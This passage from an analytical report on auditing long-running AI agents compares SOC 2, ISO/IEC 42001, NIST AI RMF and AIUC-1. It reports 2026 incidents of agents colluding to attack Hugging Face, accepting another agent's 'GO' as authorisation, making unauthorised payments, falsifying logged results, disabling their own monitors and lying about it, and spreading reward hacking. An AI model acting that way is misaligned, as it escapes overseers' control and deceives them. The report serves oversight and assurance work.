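At renewal, the reviewer should compare the new documents with the old ones and ask about any category that has disappeared, a supplier newly carved out, a change of auditor or the same exception two years running. An agent can change a lot between renewals, so giving it a new permission should also trigger a review. In its guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance similarly asks AI providers to allow for extra assessments after significant changes, including new model deployments.

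### "Fast and easy" reports

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work, and in 2026 the accounting profession openly doubted that auditors always did. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, accountants describe a market with dozens of software vendors that promise SOC 2 "compliance" within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not CPA firms, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small, that sign the reports of customers the vendors send them.

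The software is useful because it can collect settings and logs directly from a client's systems, so nobody has to exchange screenshots. Vendors also argue that it makes SOC 2 more accessible. But an accounting firm that relies on a vendor to send it clients may also accept the vendor's deadline and price. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the journal that some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Schellman and the employers of the other accountants quoted compete with those firms, but a reader with two such reports can check the claim by comparing them.

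The AICPA has responded to the concern through peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a firm's work, normally every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert that warns reviewers against relying on a single SOC 2 file. Reviewers should find out how the firm uses outside platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If the risk looks high, they may pick about five engagements from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm didn't consider each client's own risks, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may receive a deficiency in its peer-review report and have to take corrective action. AICPA staff also planned to start contacting review teams early, from 1 June, when a firm does SOC 2 work.

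A sample of five files is enough to expose a firm that copies everything, because any two will match, but it is much less likely to expose a firm that does most jobs properly and rushes a few. If one report in ten were bad, a random sample of five would include no bad ones 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Peer review also judges the firm rather than a particular report, often long after customers have relied on that report.

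The garden centres' reviewer can do some of this checking directly. Anyone can look up a firm's peer-review status and the date of its last review in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). Plante Moran, itself an accounting firm, considers it reasonable to ask for the peer-review report and to ask about any relationship with a tool provider.

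A buyer can also ask how many SOC 2 reports the firm signs in a year and how many people do the work. A firm with six qualified staff who each work 230 days a year has 1,380 working days. If it signs 600 reports, each gets 2.3 days, which seems too little time to test a year of controls.

In the report itself, a description that could fit any software company is a bad sign. So is a test section that consists mostly of "inquired of management", because then the accountant largely took the company's word. At the invented company, the controls should address forged bank details. If the report on a payment agent never mentions changed bank accounts, the accountant probably worked from a list of controls written for another company.

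### The allegations against Delve

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Delve, a compliance-software start-up once valued at $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous author, writing as DeepDelver, published a long accusation on Substack titled *Delve*. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the author as a former client who alleges that Delve generated fake compliance reports and used "US-based auditors" that were shells for foreign certification mills. The post also alleges that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures that its clients had never put in place. The accusations cover ISO 27001 certification as well as SOC 2, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

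Delve denies them. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the reports, and that its pre-filled policies and minutes are only starting points. It argues that reports overlap because many clients adopt the same standard controls. In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had halted automation that touched audit work, and offered clients free re-audits. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, stolen data and used it for a smear campaign.

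The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which a co-founder described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients said they were moving to competitors. Neither step proves the allegations, since companies also leave a supplier to avoid awkward questions from their own customers.

A buyer can learn from the case without deciding who is right. Delve says its platform gave customers a draft report to edit, and the auditors then tested the controls. Help with the system description is harmless because management has to write it anyway, but nobody should draft test results before the test. Delve's point about overlap is partly fair, because two clients with the same software settings will have similar controls. But they are much less likely to have the same risks, and they should not have identical results in every test.

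IANS, which advises security teams, warns that companies may be held liable for flawed certifications they relied on. If the garden centres accepted a report that named the wrong product and then lost money, their insurer might well ask why nobody had read the report.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The invented company chooses and pays its certification body and its accountant, and can replace them next year, so a strict auditor may lose the client to a more lenient one. This problem is more ordinary than the software and haste that Delve's critics blame, and it affects careful firms too.

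*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Over two years, the researchers and the regulator compared two groups drawn at random from 473 factories. The first group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the second group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

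Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke. The repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also cut pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on getting a favorable report.

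The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from pay or the repeated measurements. Fraud may also be easier where enforcement is weak than where accountants can lose their licences. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that honest reporting depends on who controls the auditor's income. A lenient audit of an AI management system would be harder to catch, because an ISO auditor's judgement that a risk process is "effective" is much harder to repeat than a smoke measurement.

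The garden centres can't assign the company's auditors, but they can repeat some of the checks themselves. The reviewer could pick three recent changes to the agent and ask for the approval records, or phone two suppliers whose bank details changed during a trial and ask whether anyone had called them. Larger customers could also jointly choose the accountant. If a yearly examination cost $60,000 and all 40 customers split it equally, each would pay $1,500.

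### Whether certification changes conduct

An honest audit is of little use if the management system it covers doesn't change how a company behaves. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence on this, so the best comparison is with older standards. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is closely similar. It requires policies, objectives, audits and reviews, and lets the organisation set its own level of performance.

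*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustment for earlier emissions and compliance records. Certification of a process can therefore be associated with better results even though the standard doesn't require them.

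The facilities chose whether to seek certification, and a manager who cares about pollution might both seek it and reduce emissions. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, but their evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide. American factories also had to report emissions to the government, while the invented company has no comparable duty to publish its misdirected payments. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore be hard to carry out, and a buyer should not assume that it would find the same effect.

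### The profession's reply

Accountants answer these doubts mainly by pointing to their licensing and ethics rules. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, the AICPA's Pawlicki explains that state law sets the licensing rule for SOC 2, and that licensed CPAs must also be independent and competent and are subject to professional standards. Pawlicki says most companies hire credible firms, but gives no figures, and says a boilerplate report signed by someone who did no work has "zero value".

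The independence rules also cover contracts with software vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about any arrangement that limits their ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. The journal also reports that clarified independence requirements for attestation work took effect on 15 June 2026. Certification bodies can cite their accreditation and the ban on selling consulting to the companies they audit as evidence of their independence.

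The garden centres should prefer an auditor who is subject to these safeguards. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, and most of the violations still went unreported. The risk of losing a licence has much less effect on an auditor if nobody repeats the work and the client still decides who gets next year's fee. Accreditation bodies watch only a few of a certification body's audits, and an auditor who knows that an assessor is in the room will presumably be careful that day.

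### The White House accord and the question of who may assess

Developers of the most advanced models have also recently promised independent assessments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. Its four layers are internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more sceptical and summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

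Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord promises outside audits but does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside quality checks.

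Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules. The criticism is still sound, but there may not be enough qualified assessors for stricter rules. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in a "nascent" AI assurance market, with independent third-party firms making up a relatively small portion of it.

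If the invented company's model provider is one of the accord's six signatories, the answer to the third follow-up question in the garden centres' review might soon include the phrase "independently assessed under the White House accord". The reviewer should treat this like a claim about the NIST framework and ask who did the assessment, who paid for it, what the assessor was allowed to see and what the scope left out.

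## What the three leave unexamined when agents act for long periods

Even an honest auditor with a well-chosen scope looks mainly at the company's policies, staff and controls. The hypothetical company's agent is hard to judge this way because it makes thousands of decisions between human checks. It takes 200,000 actions a month across 40 concurrent runs, or 5,000 per run.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) summarises the more than 80 substantive comments NIST received in March 2026 after asking how to secure AI agents. Commenters distinguished agents from ordinary software and chatbots because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and the ability to take many steps at machine speed.

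### Seven features and the nearest provisions

The table below gives the nearest provision in each document for seven features of long-running agents. "Requires" means a company must check the feature to meet the provision. "Permits" means the provision covers the subject, but a company could meet it without checking the feature. "Omits" means no provision addresses the subject, so a company checks the feature only if its own risk assessment leads it to. The NIST framework is voluntary, so "requires" in the last column applies only to a company that has adopted the subcategory.

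| Feature | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity and permissions | A.3.2, roles: omits | CC6.1 to CC6.3, access: requires | Measure 2.7, security: permits |
| Small actions that add up | A.6.2.6, monitoring: permits | CC7.2, anomalies: permits | Measure 2.4, behaviour in use: permits |
| Memory and goals that shift during a run | A.6.2.6, monitoring: permits | CC8.1, changes: omits | Measure 2.3, tests in realistic conditions: requires |
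| Model changes made by a supplier | A.10.3, suppliers: permits | CC3.4 and CC9.2, changes and suppliers: permits | Manage 3.2, pre-trained models: requires |
| Several agents acting together | A.6.2.4, testing: omits | CC7.2, anomalies: omits | Measure 2.4, behaviour in use: omits |
| Logs that omit reasons or can be altered | A.6.2.8, event logs: permits | CC7.2, anomalies: permits | Measure 2.8, transparency: permits |
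| Human oversight that comes too late | A.9.2, responsible use: permits | CC7.4, incident response: permits | Manage 2.4, switching off: permits |

Some of these judgements are arguable, but 13 of the 21 entries are "permits", so what a company chooses to check matters more than which document it follows.

### Whose authority the agent accepts

Of the three, SOC 2 covers an agent's access best. One point of focus in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) is that companies register, authorise and document new software before giving it credentials, and remove the credentials when the software is no longer in use. An accountant can therefore check who gave the agent access to the payment system, what it can do there and when the access ends. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with people's roles, and a company could evaluate security under NIST's Measure 2.7 without reviewing the agent's permissions.

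But an access review lists only the credentials that a company has issued, and an agent may find others. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model under test made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

An access review also doesn't show whose instructions an agent will accept. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated because its next step would affect an outside company's systems. Another agent posted "GO", and the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and continued. The invented company's agent could make a similar mistake with an email that reads "your finance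 director has approved this", while using its own credentials as intended.

### Forty payments below the limit

Suppose a fraudster poses as a new building contractor and sends one customer 40 invoices for $9,800 each during a 30-day run. The agent pays them all. Each payment is within the $10,000 limit, but together they total $392,000.

The approval control doesn't apply to payments this small. The hold on changed bank details wouldn't help either, since a new contractor has no existing details to change.

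All three documents have a monitoring provision that could catch this, but each lets the company decide what to monitor. A company with alerts for stolen passwords and unusually large payments could satisfy SOC 2's CC7.2 without adding up what one supplier received in a month, though a good auditor might ask for that total.

The company's risk criteria don't help much. The company accepts 0.2 misdirected payments a year, which limits the number of payments rather than their dollar value. The 40 payments would use up 200 years of that allowance, but nobody would know the limit had been exceeded until someone recognised the payments as fraud.

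### Memory and goals that shift during a run

An agent's behavior can change during a long run even if nobody changes its instructions. Suppose a bookkeeper thanks the agent on day 3 for paying an urgent invoice without the usual query. The agent makes a note of this, and by day 20 it has stopped querying any invoice marked "urgent".

The accountant would find nothing wrong under SOC 2's CC8.1, which covers changes that people make to the system. The instructions on file are the same as before, and there is no ticket because nobody released anything. ISO/IEC 42001 requires monitoring of the live system but lets the company decide what to monitor. NIST's Measure 2.3 is the most useful here because it calls for showing performance in conditions similar to deployment, and a company can't do that by testing a 30-day agent for five minutes.

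Some of the OpenAI agents drifted much further. One wrote in its reasoning that it had started with a test exercise but had "diverged" into work for the group. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped considering what would help their own task and began collecting access and information that might help the others.

Experimental evidence also suggests that earlier events in a conversation affect later conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems on which they could cheat. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's written notes, 39% cheated. These results support the invented company's decision to start all its tests with a long history.

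### Model changes made by a supplier

If the model supplier releases a new version on day 12 of a run, the agent may finish on a different model from the one it started on. NIST's Manage 3.2 calls for monitoring pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance, so a company that ignored such changes could not claim to meet it. Under SOC 2, companies assess significant changes and manage their suppliers, but only a point of focus specifically mentions changes in supplier relationships. A company could satisfy ISO control A.10.3 by choosing its supplier carefully and reviewing the contract, without retesting each version.

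Suppliers also differ in which of their services they monitor. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that checks whether agents are following users' instructions. The system can stop the conversation for some requests but only send an alert for others, and it doesn't cover requests made through one of OpenAI's interfaces. If the invented company used that supplier and its engineers switched to the uncovered interface, the agent would lose this protection even though the model was the same. The company could then truthfully write "our model provider monitors for misbehaviour" in a questionnaire, although that monitoring wouldn't cover its product.

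### Several agents acting together

None of the three documents has a provision on how one AI agent affects another. This is a serious omission, because an agent that behaves well alone may behave badly when it interacts with other agents.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In a typical experiment, the agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the faulty test, but an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed it. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, 94% when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 4% when they could see only honest work.

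The effect also appeared without any acceptance label. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

The results don't apply equally to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show that 94% of payment agents would copy a bad payment.

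Even so, the experiments expose a weakness in the invented company's tests. Before each release, it sends 200 forged requests to a test copy of the agent that works alone, but the 40 live agents might share a file of notes about suppliers. If one of them writes that a certain contractor's invoices "always go through without a query", the others may follow its example. The company could pass its own test every time and satisfy the ISO control on testing without ever checking whether its agents influence one another in this way.

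### Logs that omit reasons or can mislead

A log that meets ISO control A.6.2.8 might show when the agent paid the contractor, but not why it considered the invoices genuine.

The agent's written reasoning is useful evidence and could fill part of that gap, but Vaid cautions that such reasoning can leave out the actual causes of a model's behaviour. Supplier alerts may contain even less. OpenAI warns developers that its alerts can omit the reason they were issued and don't amount to a complete audit history.

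Logs can also contain false information. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in more than 7% of them, agents had deliberately made the recorded result of a command differ from what really happened. All the examples were small and easy to notice, and the investigators saw no agent manage to edit the original source of the transcripts. According to Redwood Research, the agents wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would check how they had reached their answers.

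Companies often protect a log by preventing later changes to its entries, and SOC 2 has points of focus on detecting such changes. This doesn't help if an entry was false when the system wrote it. At the invented company, an auditor should therefore compare the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't produce, such as the bank statement.

### Human oversight that comes too late

The invented company's agents together take about 278 actions an hour. If something goes wrong at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checks until 8 a.m. on Monday, they will have taken about 17,200 more actions.

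None of the three documents sets a deadline for noticing or stopping an agent's mistake. NIST's Manage 2.4 calls for a working way to switch a system off, SOC 2's CC7.4 for a response to incidents, and ISO control A.9.2 for processes for responsible use. A company could meet all three with staff who respond on the next working day. That might be fine for a tool that suggests account codes, but if an agent makes a bank transfer, the money can be gone within minutes.

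Automatic monitoring reduces the delay without removing it. OpenAI says its system reviews actions separately from the agent's work, so an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it. Stopping the conversation doesn't reverse earlier actions, and OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. That advice bears on the invented company's $10,000 limit, below which no person approves anything.

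### Why reading a sample of the log finds so little

An auditor who tries to fill these gaps by reading a random sample of the agent's actions will probably miss rare errors. Suppose 20 of the agent's 200,000 actions in a month are wrong, and the auditor reads 60 at random. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰, or about 0.6%. If the auditor repeated this every month, it would take about 14 years, on average, to find one.

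To be 95% sure of finding at least one, the auditor needs a sample so large that all 20 wrong actions escape it only 5% of the time. If the sample contains n actions, each wrong one has a chance of 1 − n/200,000 of escaping, and the chance that all 20 escape is approximately:

(1 − n/200,000)²⁰ = 0.05

This gives a sample of nearly 28,000 entries, or 14% of the log. Checking them at one minute each would take about 58 working days, roughly five times as long as the company's whole certification audit. The auditor would find, on average, about three of the 20 wrong actions. That assumes the auditor recognises them, but a payment to a thief looks much like any other payment.

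A targeted sample is far better at finding errors when the auditor knows where to look. If all 20 errors were among 1,000 entries about changed bank details, a random 60 of those entries would include at least one error about 70% of the time. But this works only for failures the auditor has thought of. The same sample would have missed the fraud with the new contractor, which involved no changed bank details.

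### What auditors sample instead

Auditors usually sample how controls operated rather than what the agent did. At the invented company, the accountant picked 25 of 240 changes to the agent to check whether a second engineer had approved them, while the ISO auditor traced 25 changes to suppliers' bank details. This is sensible because a working control protects against many errors at once and there are far fewer cases to check.

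However, none of these samples can include an action that no control covers. An auditor who checked every payment above $10,000 would still miss the 40 payments of $9,800, so a larger sample would not help.

A clean result also doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes. All 25 changes could have a second engineer's approval whether the agent makes one mistake in 10,000 actions or one in 100.

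If the control is itself an AI system, one successful test is not enough, because the model's answers can vary.

### A year between visits

The company makes 240 changes to its agent in a year, or about one every day and a half. Auditors on a four-day surveillance visit might see two or three versions, and the company may replace the latest before they finish their report. A run that begins the day after they leave ends 11 months before they return. If a fault is equally likely to start at any time between two yearly visits, it will be present for an average of six months before the next visit.

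A SOC 2 Type 2 examination is better in one respect, because the accountant looks back over the whole period, but it doesn't give customers an early warning. If a control failed on 2 July 2026 and the period ended on 30 June 2027, customers would learn of the failure from a report that the accountant couldn't finish until after the period ended.

The three documents leave some of the checking to companies. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to monitor their own systems, and certification bodies require them to report major changes between visits. One point of focus in the *Trust Services Criteria* is that management considers how fast the business is changing when it plans its evaluations. But a company reports only the changes it knows about and considers major. It probably wouldn't know about the agent's habit of paying "urgent" invoices without a query, or consider it major.

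### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the existing documents can answer that these documents already cover all seven features because they are based on risk. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't need a control called "several agents acting together" if clause 6.1.2 requires the company to identify its risks and clause 6.1.3 requires it to choose whatever controls are necessary. The standard's introduction, reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), notes that automatic decision-making can need more management than classical IT systems do. A detailed list of rules for agents might also go out of date within months.

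Most companies that commented on agent security also seem to prefer that NIST add agent-specific material to existing frameworks rather than create a parallel one. Wallsten and Lam found that this was the most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others.

The reply is partly right. The invented company identified the risk of forged emails and designed a control for it that isn't in Annex A. If an ISO auditor learned that 40 agents shared a notes file and the risk assessment never mentioned it, the auditor could reasonably write a nonconformity under clause 6.1.2. In that sense, an "omits" in the table doesn't permit a company to ignore the subject.

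But the obligation works only if someone at the company, or an auditor, thinks of the risk. OpenAI knows far more about agents than a company of 120 people. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor needs only one year of AI-related work experience, and an auditor with that little experience is unlikely to notice a risk that OpenAI missed.

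A company can also identify a risk and accept it. The invented company's competitor decided to tolerate up to two misdirected payments a year, and it could just as properly decide that shared notes need no test. The reply is even weaker for SOC 2 if the company makes no promise in its contracts about the total that one supplier can receive.

Some of the comments to NIST also support critics. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, and several other commenters considered logging standards underdeveloped. If the invented company defined an incident as "unauthorised access", its staff might not record the $392,000 as an incident, because the agent had permission to make every payment.

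A competent company should check all seven features, as the defenders say, but a certificate or a clean report is not good evidence that it has. A reader would have to look for each feature in the company's risk register.

### Which record would have revealed the Hugging Face attack

The 2026 cases are a harder test because they show when people noticed. Suppose the organisation in each case had carefully followed all three documents.

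Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages when they should have worked separately, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline dates the first message to 12 May and the breach of Hugging Face's systems to 11 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert led OpenAI staff to investigate on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and they connected the agents to the attack the next day.

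The earliest useful record would have been an incident report in late May, when the team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. ISO clause 10.2 and SOC 2's CC7.3 both call for somebody to assess such events. A good assessment would have given OpenAI about six weeks' warning, so the defenders can fairly say that ordinary incident management might have prevented this case. But the team would have had to treat a strange observation in a test as an incident.

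The event logs would have contained signs even earlier, but somebody would have had to read them. The agents sent 70,000 messages in all (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A yearly audit would have found the problem in time only if the auditors had happened to visit in May or June and asked about these tests.

OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags misconduct, but it was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. None of the three documents requires such software. The tests might also have fallen outside an audit's scope, because they were internal and ran with reduced safeguards, and a SOC 2 report on a customer product could exclude them entirely.

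The outside investigation also had a limited scope. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs were effective. They stated this limit openly. Treating their report as assurance about the safeguards would be the same mistake as a buyer ignoring the scope stated on a certificate.

### Which record would have revealed the weakened monitoring

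In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. On 3 October an agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team because somebody had earlier told it not to send messages while searching a chat history. Three days later OpenAI found that another agent had removed a monitor from a program it was moving and then told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

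Existing controls fit these cases well. Under the invented company's version of CC8.1, a second engineer would have tested and approved each change. That engineer could have seen before release that the monitor was missing, but only by reading the change itself, because the agent's summary was false. The AICPA also has an optional point of focus on checking that detection tools work.

Without such a review, the problem could last a long time, because a monitor that is switched off produces no alerts, and the lack of alerts looks like a lack of problems. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) mentions several more cases in which agents launched software with monitoring off. An auditor could find these by comparing a list of running agents with a list of monitored ones, but with only one comparison a year, an agent could finish a dozen runs unmonitored.

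By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose most of the cases until months later.

### Which record would have revealed the spread of cheating

One of Vaid's experiments shows how a control can work almost perfectly while behaviour gets worse. An AI reviewer read every agent's code and approved only one of 172 cheats. An accountant testing that reviewer would have found a 99.4% success rate and had good reason to call the control effective. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", went on to cheat themselves.

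An auditor could have found this by counting the rejections in each round of the reviewer's log, but not by checking only whether each rejection in a sample was correct. At the invented company, the equivalent would be a count of the payments the system blocks each day for each agent.

The count has to be frequent because cheating spread quickly in the 256-agent networks. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents could probably finish three rounds within a day, and an auditor who arrived months later would find a log full of correct rejections.

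## Building an evidence file for a long-running agent

A newer certification that tests the agent itself can fill some of the gaps in the three documents. But a company will mostly have to keep its own records for evidence about a whole 30-day run.

### AIUC-1 and its six domains

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard and certification for AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 controls in six domains. The middle column below follows *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), by a manager at Schellman, which audits against the standard.

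| Domain | What the assessment covers | A question about the invented company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Customer data policies, access, leaks | Can one customer's prices turn up in an email to another's supplier? |
| Security | Attacks, access controls, monitoring | Does an instruction hidden in an invoice trigger a payment? |
| Safety | Harmful outputs and human review of them | Does it threaten suppliers who complain? |
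| Reliability | False outputs, unauthorised use of tools | Does it pay invoices that don't exist? |
| Accountability | Ownership, approvals, failure plans, checks on vendors | Who answers for a misdirected payment? |
| Society | Misuse for cyberattacks or threats to national security | Could someone use its email account to attack others? |

AIUC-1 certification combines an audit with technical tests and usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the client close them, then tests the agent with attacks and other difficult situations. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba, which performs these audits, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs meant to make it misbehave). The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical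 tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a certified vendor.

This improves on the other documents, none of which requires an outsider to attack the agent and count the failures. But Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The logging control, E015, is mandatory, but a copy of the standard on myctrl.tools lists a screenshot of the logging configuration as typical evidence. A screenshot can't show whether the log was still complete on day 20 of a run.

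The vendor also decides what to certify, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The invented company could submit a version of its agent that reads invoices but can't schedule payments. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

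### What 900 tests do not show

KPMG (2026) announced on 27 August that aIQ Capture, an agent platform it developed, was AIUC-1 certified after more than 900 technical tests. These included tests for false outputs, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

The announcement doesn't give the pass rate, the number of tests of each kind, the severity of any failures or the length of each test. If each of the 900 tests took five actions, they would total 4,500 actions, fewer than the invented company's agent takes in an average run. If the tests were short and each started afresh, they also couldn't show whether a bad habit the agent developed on day 3 persisted to day 20.

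Test counts from different certifications are also hard to compare. Sensiba mentions thousands of prompts and KPMG more than 900 tests, but one test might contain several prompts. A buyer would learn more from a single result such as "the agent followed hidden instructions in four of 200 invoices, on model version 7".

### Who writes, tests, certifies and insures

AIUC does several jobs that different organisations do for ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2.

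| Job | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | National accreditation bodies | State licensing authorities | AIUC |
| Examines the company's records | Certification body | CPA firm | An auditor that AIUC has approved |
| Tests the agent's behaviour | Nobody, as a rule | Nobody, as a rule | AIUC |
| Issues the result | Certification body | CPA firm | AIUC |

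Schellman was the first auditor that AIUC approved, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full approval on 4 November. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI performs only the audit of operational controls. These firms call themselves "accredited" or "authorised", but their approval comes from AIUC, which owns the standard, whereas an accreditation body such as ANAB has no stake in ISO/IEC 42001.

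AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and the certification makes a client eligible for it. Zeltser cites a critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC could attract more clients by making the tests easier, and would then earn money from both the certificates and the policies. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, whose ratings were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated paid them.

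AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on certified agents. The notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, describe the tester as having "skin in the game".

The reply has some force, since a SOC 2 accountant doesn't pay when a client's agent sends money to a thief, but how much depends on who bears the losses. Suppose AIUC earned $40,000 a year from certifying a client, and passing a weak agent raised the yearly chance of a $1 million claim by two percentage points. The expected extra loss would be $20,000 a year, less than the fee. The insurance is placed through Lloyd's of London, according to the same notes, and if other insurers there bore 90% of the loss, AIUC's share would be only $2,000. These figures are invented, but a buyer could ask AIUC for the real ones. The incentive to reject weak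 agents also disappears if the client buys no insurance, and it is weak for harms that rarely lead to a claim, such as a plumber waiting nine days for $6,000.

A more ordinary problem is that AIUC helps clients close gaps before it tests them. Sigman says this help includes updating policies and technical implementation. ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from selling that kind of help to a company it audits. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC itself recommended that "functionally independent" people review financial institutions' AI. The outside auditor adds some independence, but AIUC still runs the tests that give its certificate value.

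Some firms also have more than one relationship with AIUC. KPMG is joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape the standard. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, has had its agents certified, and AIUC says Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits. A buyer should know about these relationships, though they don't show that the tests were lenient.

### The joint offering with SOC 2

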